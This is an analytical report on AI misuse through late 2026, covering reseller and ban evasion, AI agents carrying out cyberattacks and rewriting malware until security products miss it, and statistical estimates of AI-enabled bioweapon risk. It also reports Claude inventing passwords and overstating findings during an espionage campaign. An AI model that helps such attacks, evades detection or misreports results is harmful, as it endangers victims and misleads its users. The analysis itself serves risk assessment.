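Anthropic blocks access from countries such as China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, but resellers buy access elsewhere and pass it on. This makes it hard for the company to know who its users are. The account behind the orthopoxvirus application belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, who together exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. An investigator who assumed that the account had only one user would have attributed all of those messages to the same person.

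Sometimes even the user doesn't know which model is answering. According to Anthropic, the Chinese company Moonshot secretly forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days and showed the customers Claude's answers as if its own Kimi model had written them. A weapons engineer who chose Kimi to avoid monitoring by an American company could still have appeared in Anthropic's records, though probably not by name.

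Bans don't stop a determined reseller for long. The operator of the platform that served the chikungunya researchers returned within days and, within weeks, was using new accounts to develop the platform further. The research also continued, and Claude helped edit the results.

Other activity is out of a developer's reach from the start:

- **Open-weight models.** Anyone can download these and run them on their own computers, where no company can monitor them. The Chinese user who planned attacks on air defenses ran a private model alongside Claude, and Anthropic could see only Claude's share of the work.
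- **Rival services.** The chikungunya researchers' platform sent requests that Claude would refuse to a competitor's model. Gounder notes that Anthropic did not say which model this was or whether it answered. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) likewise observes that attackers may use different models at different points in an operation.
- **Private deployments.** Some business customers have agreements under which the developer keeps no record of their conversations. The same platform used such a service to hide what its scientists were asking. Anthropic could learn about the platform partly because its developers did some of their own work through other accounts.
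- **Well-disguised work.** A request for a price quotation looks the same whether the buyer is a hospital or an arms factory. Anthropic found the Russian purchasing operation hard to identify because each request seemed mundane.

Developers also see little of what users do after a conversation ends. In one hacking case, OpenAI acknowledged that it could not independently verify anything the users did off its platform. Anthropic knew of the rocket test in Yemen only because the group came back with questions. If the rocket had flown well, the group might have had no reason to mention it.

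Most of these gaps hide misuse, so the true amount is probably larger than the published cases suggest. They also hide the people best able to avoid detection. A capable group using a good open-weight model, for example, might never appear in any developer's report. But a company that reports its most notable cases can also make the average misuser look more skilled and more dangerous than they are.

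### What the companies gain by publishing

No US law required Anthropic to publish its cases, as Gounder points out, so each company decides which misuse the public hears about. Anthropic has reasons to publish besides public safety. Stories about foreign scientists going to great lengths to use Claude make Claude look good, and the cases support policies that Anthropic favors, including restrictions on foreign access and special programs for vetted users. The National (2026) quoted a social-media user who complained that "Anthropic says more stuff that cannot be verified". The complaint has some merit, because although Weber and a second outside expert, the microbiologist Susan Monarez, reviewed the report before publication, reading a report does not verify the conversations behind it.

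Google has a more direct interest, since its November summary of autonomous attacks also promotes a Google product for defending against them. OpenAI's choice of which cases to publish deserves scrutiny too. In June 2026, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* exposed Chinese accounts that blamed AI data centers for rising electricity prices. OpenAI has a large commercial stake in that debate. The public learned about the questions on poisons and biological weapons from a newspaper the following month.

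Anthropic disclosed that Claude had written much of the code that let the chikungunya researchers' platform send refused requests elsewhere, and that Anthropic's bans had kept the operator out for only a few days. These admissions are easier to believe because they embarrass the company, which would have had little reason to include them if it wanted only to look vigilant.

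## Cyberattacks, where misuse rose with capability

Outsiders can check developers' accounts of hacking better than their accounts of the weapons cases, because victims often notice break-ins, government agencies help them recover, and in some countries companies have to report stolen data to a regulator. By late 2026 these outside sources agreed with the developers that attackers were using AI more, and that AI was carrying out attacks as well as giving advice. AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 on their own initiative, so that incident isn't part of this rise in misuse.

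### From assistant to operator

In August 2025, Anthropic described a criminal who had used Claude Code, its programming tool, to steal data from at least 17 organizations and threaten to publish it unless they paid. The victims included healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies, and some of the demands exceeded $500,000. Claude looked for ways into networks, helped to break in, sorted the stolen files and worked out what each victim could afford to pay. A gang would normally divide these jobs among several people.

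The Chinese espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed that November went further. The attackers tried to break into about 30 organizations and succeeded with a few. They chose the targets and approved a handful of important steps in each attack, such as moving from scouting a network to breaking into it, and left the rest to Claude. Claude sometimes slowed them down by reporting passwords that didn't work or presenting public information as a secret it had found.

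The techniques in that campaign were unremarkable. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, count 30 of them, and dozens of medium-risk attackers used about as many. The campaign stood out because of its scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it run a command, read the result and choose the next step. With good scaffolding, the model could carry an attack from one stage to the next without waiting for a person.

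By September 2026, Anthropic had found the same method in every class of attacker it investigated, from intelligence services to lone individuals. The table compares the two 2025 cases with two that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

| Case | Scale | What people did | What AI did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion, disclosed August 2025 | At least 17 organizations | One criminal set the goals and demanded the money | Scouting, help with break-ins, sorting stolen files, advice on ransoms |
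| Chinese espionage, disclosed November 2025 | About 30 targets, a few breached | Chose targets and approved key steps | About 80–90% of the work |
| Russian-linked espionage, disclosed September 2026 | More than 20 organizations targeted, hundreds of gigabytes stolen | Directed the break-ins and refined the automated workflows | Scouting, phishing, parts of the break-ins, data theft, repair of detected malware |
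| Extortion by suspected ShinyHunters affiliates, disclosed September 2026 | Data from about 200 organizations through one supplier, and from thousands through another | Set general goals and made the demands | Nearly all the work in the theft from the 200 |

The Russian-linked group mainly spied on Ukraine and its supporters. It stole the software kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days working out how the product was built and who supplied the parts. It also took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government agency in North Africa. Public reporting connects the group to Midnight Blizzard, which Western governments attribute to Russian intelligence.

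In the most worrying part of that operation, AI agents noticed that a security product had detected the group's malware and kept changing the malware until the product no longer recognized it. Spies used to have to pay programmers to replace a tool that defenders had learned to detect. Anthropic thinks capable attackers can now, "at least in theory", replace tools faster than defenders can learn to detect them.

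ShinyHunters is a criminal collective known for stealing data and threatening to leak it. One of its suspected affiliates used a single stolen credential to gain full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. In other attacks, affiliates took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and got into an airline's systems, which held tens of millions of passenger records. The attackers often had the AI make sense of a victim's network.

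Anthropic's conclusion that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers" is stronger than its cases justify. One group that targeted about 50 organizations included two undergraduates, but they were studying computing, and one had interned at a security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking. A lone French-speaking activist who stole about 140,000 records, some of which revealed people's political opinions, had built a custom scanning tool. These people already had technical skills, and AI made up for their lack of a team.

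The attackers in the hacking cases used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. None of the cases involved its strongest models, Claude Fable and Claude Mythos, which have extra safeguards against hacking. The rise in misuse therefore came from the capabilities of widely available models, and the most capable models of 2026 may have contributed little to it.

### The 832 banned accounts

Guru and colleagues at Anthropic analyzed 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarized what each account had done and matched the actions to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' tactics and techniques. This produced 13,873 observations covering 482 techniques.

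They then gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, which adds up how threatening the user appeared, how much the model contributed to the harm the user wanted, and how much damage resulted or could have resulted. Because the three are added, a zero on one doesn't cancel the other two, so someone who builds working malware but has no known victim still gets a substantial score. The drawback, which Guru and colleagues acknowledge, is that the score doesn't predict whether an attack would succeed.

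| Finding | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Used AI to hide an attack or get past defenses | 84.4% |
| Used Claude Code | 80% |
| Used AI to develop attack tools, mostly malware | 69% |
| Used AI to move from one computer to another inside a victim's network | 6.5% |
| Scored medium risk or higher, first half of the year | 33.5% |
| Scored medium risk or higher, second half | 56.1% |

Most of these users wanted help with preparation. Only 54 used AI to move through a network they had already entered, but their average score was 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. Over the year, use of AI to develop attack tools fell by 12% and use of AI to find accounts on a victim's systems rose by 8.9%, so more users were apparently asking Claude to take part in live attacks.

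The rise from 33.5% to 56.1% is the most important result and the hardest to interpret. Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may explain part of it. For changes in how accounts were selected to explain the whole rise, accounts of medium or higher risk would have had to become about two and a half times as likely to enter the sample, relative to low-risk accounts. That is a large change for six months, but possible for a company that was improving its tools for catching dangerous users. The most likely explanation seems to be a real shift towards riskier use, exaggerated somewhat by better detection.

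Anthropic selected these 832 accounts from a larger number of banned accounts because they had enough detail to match to the catalogue. An AI agent that runs commands leaves a fuller record than a short conversation, so the selection may have favored users of Claude Code. The 80% is therefore probably too high for malicious users in general.

Technical skill was a poor guide to risk. Its correlation with the rest of the score was only 0.28, on a scale where 1 means the two rise together perfectly. Some moderately skilled users asked for the same dangerous help as experts. But the study shows what people asked Claude to do, and a user who asks for an expert-level attack may still fail to carry it out.

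### The autumn of 2026

On November 3, 2026, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned of a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in cyber incidents. AI was finding software flaws so quickly that the developers of Linux, an operating system that runs much of the internet, had fixed more than a thousand in a month. Experts had not yet seen a matching rise in the number of flaws attackers exploited, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026).

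Three weeks later, the agency announced that it had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. This probably doesn't contradict its earlier statement, which was about the large number of newly discovered flaws. In the attacks it had now observed, "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel", according to the NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*. Attackers were finding forgotten passwords and badly configured systems that had been there for years.

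The agency attributed the falling cost of attacks largely to "agentic offensive frameworks", which take a goal in ordinary language and direct a language model through the stages of an attack. Security professionals designed these frameworks to test an organization's defenses with its permission. Attackers combined them with cheap open-weight models, which by then were only months behind the best closed ones, or with model access from illegal resellers. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, names Artex as the framework attracting the most attention. It works quickly and searches exhaustively, but it is noisy, so defenders who are watching can spot it.

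American agencies gave a similar account. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had responded to "numerous incidents" involving such frameworks at federal agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure operators, according to its *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026). On December 5 the FBI warned, in *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), of campaigns since at least October against organizations around the world, including governments and police forces. The title uses "super intelligence" because a Trump administration order requires the FBI to write that instead of "artificial intelligence", according to Skinner (2026) in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*. Switzerland, Italy and Germany issued comparable alerts, according to Otto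 (2026) in *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks*.

None of these warnings included a count, and CISA declined to tell reporters how many federal agencies attackers had breached with these frameworks. Not every breach that autumn can be attributed to AI. Greig (2026), in *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*, lists recent breaches at the departments of Defense, Treasury, Transportation, Justice and Agriculture, among others, but does not limit the list to AI-assisted attacks. Officials blamed most of that autumn's widespread computer outages on technical faults.

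The best numbers come from Japan, where companies have to report leaks of personal data. The table uses monthly figures from the Personal Information Protection Commission's *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向*, a summary of recent leaks caused by unauthorized access.

| 2026 | Reports of unauthorized access | Reports per day |
|---|---|---|
| April | 166 | 5.5 |
| May | 163 | 5.3 |
| June | 185 | 6.2 |
| July | 212 | 6.8 |
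| August | 235 | 7.6 |
| September | 303 | 10.1 |
| October 1–16 | 830 | 51.9 |

The daily rate in October was about five times that of September. Companies filed two-thirds as many reports in sixteen days as in the whole previous fiscal year, when they filed 1,256, according to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026). The total of 260 million affected since April counts many people more than once, because it is about twice Japan's population.

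The number of separate attacks probably rose less steeply than the number of reports. When a company's contractor loses data, both may report the same incident, so one breach at a supplier with many clients could produce many reports. The commission also dates each case by when it received the report, and news of an attack can prompt other companies to check their systems and find older break-ins. Even if every October incident had produced two reports and every September incident only one, the daily rate of incidents would still have risen more than two and a half times.

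The commission's table doesn't separate attacks that used AI from those that didn't. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) describes many of the attacks as powered by AI tools. The timing supports this, since the Japanese surge came shortly after the rise the British agency observed, and no other obvious change would explain a jump of this size within weeks. Firms that help hacked companies recover saw a smaller increase elsewhere. Greig reports that they told Reuters they had handled 30% to 100% more breaches over the previous month than a year earlier. Some were so busy that they turned victims away, so their caseloads understate the rise.

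### What the skeptics got right

In February 2025, Kamilė Lukošiūtė and Adam Swanda argued in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* that testers focused too much on what models could do. To estimate risk, testers also needed to know whether real attackers would adopt the models and how much damage they could do with them. When the two researchers applied this approach to models acting as hackers' assistants, they rated the risk as moderate. The models usually agreed to help, but their answers were only moderately accurate.

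That was a reasonable judgment of the chatbots of early 2025, but it has little bearing on agents that carry out attacks. The argument about method has held up better. Nobody could have predicted from a model's score on a hacking test in 2025 that the surge would come in the autumn of 2026, because the timing depended on who adopted the technology and how.

In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (March 2026) looked for AI adoption among cybercriminals, using a collection of more than 100 million posts from the forums and chat channels where they talk to each other. They reported that AI had not significantly lowered the skill needed to enter cybercrime, and they saw little evidence of widespread disruption to its technical side. Skilled people were using AI for ordinary programming. Beginners found it less useful than ready-made attack scripts. AI had made the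 most difference in areas that criminals had already automated, such as networks of fake social media accounts, manipulation of search results and some romance scams.

Events in the autumn of 2026 made several of these findings out of date. The FBI now says that Artex lets people "with minimal technical expertise" run complex operations against several targets at once, a reduction in required skill that the forum posts had not shown. Hughes and colleagues had written that a "crime-gang-in-a-box", a package that would let one person automate the work of a whole gang, was entirely hypothetical. An agentic framework with a cheap model now comes close to doing this for breaking in and stealing data, although the user still has to turn the stolen data into money. They had also written that the best-known cases of AI-assisted hacking almost always involved states, but the ShinyHunters affiliates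 and the French-speaking activist don't fit that pattern.

But their explanation of how criminals adopt technology has held up well. They argued that the criminal underground rarely invents anything and usually adapts tools that legitimate industry has built, which is what happened with software for testing defenses. They also found that beginners preferred ready-made scripts to writing their own code with a chatbot. That fits too, because a framework is a ready-made product that contains an AI. It spread once someone had packaged it so that users no longer needed to know what to ask the AI for.

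Hughes and colleagues were also right to doubt that AI would bring many new techniques. CISA and the NCSC both found that the frameworks use familiar methods to exploit known weaknesses. There may be exceptions. According to Greig, Amazon reported that Chinese hackers breaching Asian universities had allegedly used a framework called Cairn to find a previously unknown flaw.

The study may have understated how quickly criminals adopted AI. It covered the cybercrime underground but not states or serious organized crime, so it could not have detected the Russian-linked group. People who have found a profitable method also have little reason to describe it on a forum. Hughes and colleagues distrust reports from AI companies and security firms because both benefit from making a small experiment look like a major threat. That criticism of the developers' reports is fair, but it applies less easily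 to a Japanese regulator's count of leaks.

In November 2025, the public learned that AI could do most of the work in a sophisticated attack. The marked rise in misuse came about ten months later, after frameworks and cheap models had made that ability available to people who couldn't build it themselves. In the spring of 2026, before that rise, a skeptic could reasonably have concluded that criminals weren't much interested.

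### Why hacking is different

A cyberattack can be carried out entirely on computers, so an AI agent can both write an attack program and run it. A chatbot can only describe how to build a bomb, and a person still has to get the materials and assemble it. Of the seven steps between a capable model and a catastrophe, the one that involves materials and physical work almost disappears for cyberattacks.

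Failure is also cheap. A bomber whose device doesn't work may be injured or arrested, and has used up materials and months of preparation. A hacker who fails to get into one company moves on to the next. Let *p* be the chance that an attempt succeeds, *v* what a success brings in and *c* the cost of an attempt. Attacking makes money on average when

*p × v > c*

With invented numbers, suppose one hacking attempt in a hundred succeeds and each success brings in $5,000, so an attempt brings in $50 on average. A hacker whose time costs $200 per attempt would lose $150 on average, but one using an AI agent that costs $5 per attempt would make $45. A thousand attempts with the agent would cost $5,000 and bring in $50,000, even with 990 failures.

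In this example, AI has made a whole class of small companies worth attacking without raising the chance of success or adding any new techniques. The agencies' point that the methods are familiar is therefore only partly reassuring, because AI can greatly increase the expected harm just by making attempts more numerous. CISA similarly describes the frameworks as raising the number of organizations that attackers target and the variety of routes they try. The NCSC makes the same point about neglected systems, where a forgotten key that might have gone unnoticed for years "can be found in minutes".

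Hackers also learn quickly whether something worked. The Russian-linked group's agents could check whether a security product had recognized their malware, change it and check again. By contrast, the group in Yemen that used Claude to develop a guided rocket had to build and launch one to find out that something was wrong. A model that makes many mistakes is far more useful when it can test each answer immediately, because testing exposes errors that a human user might miss. The passwords Claude invented in the espionage campaign were a nuisance, but they failed as soon as someone tried them.

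Misuse could also rise without AI creating a new kind of offender, because many attackers were already active. Long before language models, criminals had built an industry in which some sell access to hacked systems, others rent out tools and others collect the ransom. States employ professional hackers too. Most of these attackers want money or information, so they have a reason to attack every day and to adopt anything that makes the work cheaper. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) describes AI as unlikely to change attackers' goals fundamentally but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency.

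These differences limit what the cyber record can prove about biological weapons. That record shows that people will misuse a capable model on a large scale when doing so is cheap, profitable and easy to repeat, and making a pathogen is none of these. It also makes it less plausible that safeguards and a general lack of interest would keep AI misuse rare everywhere.

Defenders have advantages in this domain too. A company can restore its systems from backups, cancel stolen passwords and fix a flaw on thousands of machines overnight. The NCSC believes organizations could have prevented nearly all the attacks it saw by following established good practice. The agency's David Chismon nevertheless expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defense isn't yet mature enough to rely on.

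### The Binance theft and the meaning of catastrophe

In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, in the largest known loss of the autumn. The FBI blamed North Korea, as The Record reported that November in *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*. Binance's own investigation described months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool, according to the technology site Futurism.

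People disagree about how much AI contributed to the theft. The security executive Ori Segal points out that the hijacked tool belonged to Binance and that the other steps needed no AI. He told The Jerusalem Post that what was new was "not that the attacker had AI. It is that the victim did". On this account, the theft is weak evidence on whether AI makes hackers more capable. The tool was useful to them because Binance had given it access to something valuable, and a badly protected program without AI might have served them equally well.

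AI can still increase the danger when a company lets an AI tool read outside messages and act on its systems, because the tool gives attackers something new to manipulate. The FBI's December warning advises companies to prevent such tools from making payments without human approval. Hughes and colleagues had noted that many of AI's first effects on cybercrime would probably come from its adoption by legitimate businesses. Tests of a model's hacking ability don't measure this risk.

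The theft fell far short of a catastrophic incident, since it would take about thirty-two thefts of that size to cause $200 billion in damage. The loss exceeds the $1 billion threshold in the Californian and New York laws, but those laws concern harm to which an AI model materially contributes, and AI's role in the theft is disputed. Even if AI was essential, the loss was smaller than that caused by the NotPetya worm of 2017.

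No other known AI-assisted cyberattack comes closer. The espionage cases may have seriously harmed Ukraine's security, but nobody has quantified the harm or linked it to mass deaths. ShinyHunters affiliates claimed that they could remotely control electric car chargers in the homes of one energy company's customers. Such access could have physical effects, but Anthropic reports no damage. Most of the other attackers wanted data or money. The profit motive makes attacks frequent, but it also gives many attackers a reason to stop well short of disaster, because a criminal who wants a ransom needs the victim to survive and pay.

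The definition of a catastrophic incident also misses harm that builds up gradually. If AI made 40,000 extra breaches possible in a year and each cost $5 million, the damage would reach $200 billion, though no single attack would stand out. The public figures for 2026 count breaches and stolen records and don't show how close the world is to that total.

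## How much the absence of a catastrophe can tell us

In May 2025, Anthropic released its first model with extra protections against biological misuse. As far as anyone knows, nobody used AI to cause a catastrophe in the about 18 months between then and December 2026. Whether this is surprising depends on how often catastrophes would happen if the warnings were right.

If catastrophes happen independently of one another at an average rate of *r* a year, the chance of seeing none in *t* years is

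*P(none) = e⁻ʳᵗ*

where *e* is about 2.718. At two catastrophes a year, one would expect three in 18 months, and the chance of seeing none is e⁻³, or about 5%.

| Average rate of catastrophes | Chance of 18 months without one |
|---|---|
| Four a year | 0.2% |
| Two a year | 5% |
| One a year | 22% |
| One every two years | 47% |
| One every 14 years | 90% |
| One every 100 years | 98.5% |

Doctors use the same reasoning when a treatment has not yet harmed anyone. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) was written for surgeons who were reporting operations with no deaths or complications. If a complication has not occurred in *n* patients, its true risk could still be as high as 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. After 100 patients without a complication, the risk could still be 3%. This "rule of three" uses 3 because, when three events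 are expected, the chance of seeing none is about 5%. If we count years instead of patients, 18 months without a catastrophe rule out only rates above two a year (3/1.5).

Two a year is an upper limit on the rate of AI-enabled catastrophes, not an estimate of it. The true rate could be far lower, or even zero. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug safety, warns that the rule can make side effects nobody has seen look more frequent than they are.

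The quiet period is still strong evidence against a wave of catastrophes. Someone who in May 2025 gave even odds to a rate of two catastrophes a year and a rate of one every few centuries should now give the higher rate about a 5% chance. But the numerical forecasts were far below two a year. In the 2022 tournament that Williams describes, the median expert forecast that non-state groups alone would carry out two deadly biological attacks by 2050. That is one every 14 years, and at that rate we should expect a quiet 18 months.

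### Why fewer than 18 months may count

The limit of two a year holds only if attackers had a dangerous model throughout the 18 months. If the period for biological weapons starts instead with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic assessed no earlier than February 2026, at most ten months remain, and the rule of three can exclude only rates above 3.6 a year.

Attackers also need time to prepare. Righetti combined forecasters' estimates of how long would-be attackers persist and estimates of how likely they are to succeed after that long. Among people with a science or engineering degree, 63% of the predicted successes in making a virus came from those who worked at it for at least a year. Most such people who started in May 2025 would have had little chance of finishing before mid-2026. A good model might shorten the work, but it would have to do so by a lot for the first few months without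 an attack to be strong evidence.

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises readers to ask how thoroughly anyone looked for harm when a report says none was found. People would notice thousands of deaths, but investigators might mistake a deliberate outbreak for a natural one, or never learn that the attacker had used AI. If they would recognize only half of all AI-enabled catastrophes, the upper limit on the rate of such catastrophes, based on 18 months without a recognized one, rises from two a year to four.

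Finally, the companies had safeguards in place. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) says that a lack of incidents under a treaty restricting AI development would be "weak evidence" for relaxing the restrictions, because it's far from clear that development without them would be just as safe. Similarly, a quiet period with safeguards is poor evidence about the risk without them, which is the risk Righetti estimates at 1.0%.

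### Comparing a 0.3% risk with a 1.5% risk

When experts have put numbers on their warnings, the risks have been much smaller than two catastrophes a year. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts put the risk of a deadly human-caused epidemic in 2028 at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched top virologists. For illustration, we can treat these as constant yearly risks since May 2025.

At 0.3% a year, the chance of 18 months without an epidemic is 0.997 to the power of 1.5, or 0.9955. At 1.5%, it is 0.9776. Someone who started with even odds between the two should update as follows:

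*P(1.5% is right, given no epidemic) = 0.9776 / (0.9776 + 0.9955) = 49.55%*

The quiet period has changed the probability of the higher risk by less than half a percentage point. These figures give people who were worried in May 2025 no reason to be noticeably less worried now, and they don't show that people who were calm were right.

Each additional year without a catastrophe provides little evidence. It multiplies the odds on the higher risk by 0.985/0.997, or about 0.988, so moving from even odds to three to one against it would take about 91 quiet years. Separating Righetti's two figures, 0.15% and 1.0%, to the same degree would take almost 130 years. The models will change many times before then, so nobody will observe enough quiet years with the same level of AI.

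A fivefold difference in risk still matters a great deal. If an epidemic of this kind killed a million people, a yearly risk of 0.3% would mean 3,000 expected deaths a year, and a risk of 1.5% would mean 15,000. A government would spend very different amounts on prevention in the two cases, yet for decades it would be unable to tell which risk it faced.

### Turning a test result into a yearly risk

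Because so few catastrophes have happened, estimates of catastrophic risk have to come from other evidence. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) finds that this is mainly capability evaluations and expert assessments. Righetti's model, published by GovAI, is a detailed attempt to turn such evidence into an estimate. It covers individuals or groups of up to five people who engineer a virus to start an epidemic, which he defines as more than 10,000 deaths within three years. It leaves out states, larger groups and weapons that don't spread from person to person.

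The model starts from two hypothetical test results. In one, AI enables an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to make an influenza virus in a laboratory within three months. In the other, AI helps such graduates write an attack plan that judges chosen by the US national security community rate seven out of nine. In a 2023 study, teams with only the internet scored 3.5.

Righetti then multiplies six quantities:

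*expected deaths a year = A × L × O × R × E × D*

The table shows his central values for the first four. Where there are two figures, the second applies once AI has produced both test results.

| Input | Biology PhDs with laboratory training | Science and engineering graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A*: people who could afford the equipment | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| *L*: share who could make a virus in a laboratory | 20%, then 40% | 1%, then 11% | 0.1%, then 1% |
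| *O*: share of those who would also overcome practical obstacles and avoid arrest | About 67% | 26–33% | 26–33% |
| *R*: people per million who would try in a given year | 0.3 | 0.03, then 0.06 | 0.01, then 0.02 |

Multiplying *A*, *L* and *O* gives the number of people able to engineer a virus, and *R* turns this into a number of attacks a year. *E*, the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic, is about 20%, which gives the yearly risks of 0.15% and 1.0%. *D*, the deaths in such an epidemic, is about 2.5 million, so expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year.

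Multiplying the central values will not give exactly these results, because Righetti gave each input a range and ran 100,000 simulations. The 14,000 figure is the median. The average would be higher because a few simulations produce enormous death tolls.

The number of able people grows elevenfold but the risk grows only sevenfold, because nearly all the newly able people come from groups that are much less likely to try. *O* doesn't change, even though the AI in this scenario is good at planning. Righetti assumes the newly able people are less competent than those who could manage without AI, and that the AI's help with planning roughly makes up for this.

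Righetti also assumes that people outside the PhD group become twice as likely to try once AI makes success more likely. This is plausible, but no laboratory test could confirm it. Without this assumption, his central values would give a risk about 40% lower. Raising ability and intent together has a much larger effect than raising either alone. In the simulations, expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year if only graduates' laboratory success rises to 10%, and below 33,000 if only their willingness to try rises, to one in a million. If both rise, expected deaths exceed 100,000 a year.

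### The weakest inputs

Righetti thinks the evidence is weakest on how many people would try (*R*) and on whether a virus they could make would cause an epidemic, which largely determines *E*.

For *R*, he looked at past attempts to get biological weapons, which suggest about 0.01 attempts a year per million graduates. He also guessed that attempts to start an epidemic might be as common as recorded plots to kill American presidents, which gives about 0.1. Forecasters' estimates for graduates ranged from 0.01 to 100. The estimated number of deaths is proportional to *R*, so if all the rates in the table are ten times too high, that estimate is too.

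Public records may miss most attempts. For ricin, which can't cause an epidemic, Righetti counts about eight public incidents in the United States this century, or roughly one every three years. Some experts he interviewed felt strongly that more than ten people a year intend to use it. If attempts to make a virus go unrecorded to the same extent, *R* is much too low. But people who intend to use a poison may do very little about it, and making a virus takes far more work.

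*E* is the product of three judgments. Righetti gives a 40% chance that at least one known design could cause an epidemic, a 50% chance that the attacker picks one that could, and an 80% chance that it then spreads. The product is 16%, which he rounds to 20%. Experts split into two camps on whether such a design exists. Nobody can responsibly settle this by experiment, so much of the uncertainty will remain however good the tests of AI become.

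Eleven reviewers gave similar medians, but they had first read a draft with Righetti's reasoning, which makes their agreement less reassuring. The model is mainly useful for showing where people disagree. Someone who finds 1.0% absurdly high has to say which input is wrong, and some of the inputs can be checked.

### Failed attempts, arrests and small attacks

*Rare Events* (2009), a study by JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, points out that a rare attack follows a series of steps, each more likely than the attack itself. People form a grievance, look for a weapon, and try to get materials, which they often fail to do. Because these steps happen more often than catastrophes, they reveal a change in risk much sooner.

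Righetti's figures allow a rough estimate of how much sooner. He applies *R* only to people who are able to engineer a virus. If the same rates held for everyone in his three groups, there would be about 2.6 serious attempts a year worldwide before AI produced the two test results and 5.2 a year afterwards. If the true rate stayed at 2.6 and investigators recorded every attempt, they would need on average about 17 months of records to reach three to one against the higher rate, or about 14 years if they recorded one attempt in ten. If they counted only epidemics, they would need almost 130 years without one. The real number of attempts may be lower, since people who expect to fail are less likely to try.

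No terrorist has caused an epidemic, but one database that Righetti uses lists 48 attempts by individuals to obtain biological weapons, ten of them successful. Failed attacks can also be a warning. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released anthrax near Tokyo in 1993 but hurt nobody because it had used a harmless vaccine strain, so a count of catastrophes would have missed the attack. Two years later the cult attacked the Tokyo subway with sarin, a nerve agent, killing 12 people and injuring thousands.

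We can use small incidents to estimate the risk of a catastrophe only if they are early stages of one. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* cites 370 AI incidents in 2025, 211 of them attributed to malicious actors. None of those 211 was a catastrophe, so by the rule of three, at most about 1.4% of such incidents would be catastrophic. But we can learn almost nothing about the risk of a deliberate epidemic from this limit, because someone who uses AI for fraud isn't attempting mass murder. The bombers who consulted chatbots are a closer match, but they weren't trying to grow a virus.

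A JASON calculation about conventional terrorism shows the method and its limits. JASON used the death tolls of 9,101 fatal attacks between 1968 and 2006 to estimate a 7% chance of another attack on the scale of September 11, 2001 somewhere in the world within ten years. The estimate holds only if large attacks follow the same pattern as small ones. JASON warns that a weapon terrorists have never used, such as a nuclear bomb, could make the largest attacks more likely than the pattern implies. An AI-assisted epidemic would be another such case, so nobody can estimate its probability by extrapolating from these attacks.

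For biological attacks, JASON therefore proposes collecting hoaxes, expressions of intent, purchases of restricted materials and failed attempts, and checking how these relate to small successful attacks. To apply this to AI, investigators would also have to record whether each person used a model, what information they got from it and how far their attempt progressed. If attempts increased but all still failed at the same point as before, that would suggest that AI affects people's ambitions more than their abilities.

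A record has to be nearly complete before an absence of cases in it means much. *Missing data as data* uses the example of burglary. If 99% of a city's people report that they had no burglaries, burglary is probably rare there, but if only 10% answer and they all report none, one can't be nearly as confident. By this standard, the public record of biological plots is poor. Righetti quotes a 2022 US government assessment saying that state and local police don't have to report ideologically motivated crimes they handle themselves. Intelligence agencies may know of more cases, so their private estimates of *R* could be much better than any in the public debate.

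### Is a forecast empty if no quiet period can refute it?

Critics can fairly complain that someone seems to have made no prediction if they warn of a catastrophe but say that decades without one would prove nothing. JASON takes a similar view of the models. It says that validating predictions of rare events that have not occurred is "simply not possible", and concludes that nobody should rely on unvalidated models. It also rejects the idea that the threat is too urgent for normal scientific standards.

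Adding a deadline to a forecast doesn't solve the problem. In 2008, a US commission predicted that terrorists would "more likely than not" use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere in the world by the end of 2013. No such mass-casualty attack followed, but one miss is weak evidence even against a forecast this bold. If a rival forecast had put the chance at 5%, and both had seemed equally credible at first, five years without an attack would have made the rival only about twice as likely to be right. The Cato Institute's *predicting alarmism* raised a better objection at the time, that the commission's report never explained in its more than 100 pages where its figure came from. Without that explanation, nobody could work out afterwards which assumption had been wrong.

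A forecast built from separate steps can fail at any of them, and most of the steps can be tested within a few years. This is the best answer to the critics, but only if forecasters accept unwelcome results. Several results would count against the warnings about biological weapons.

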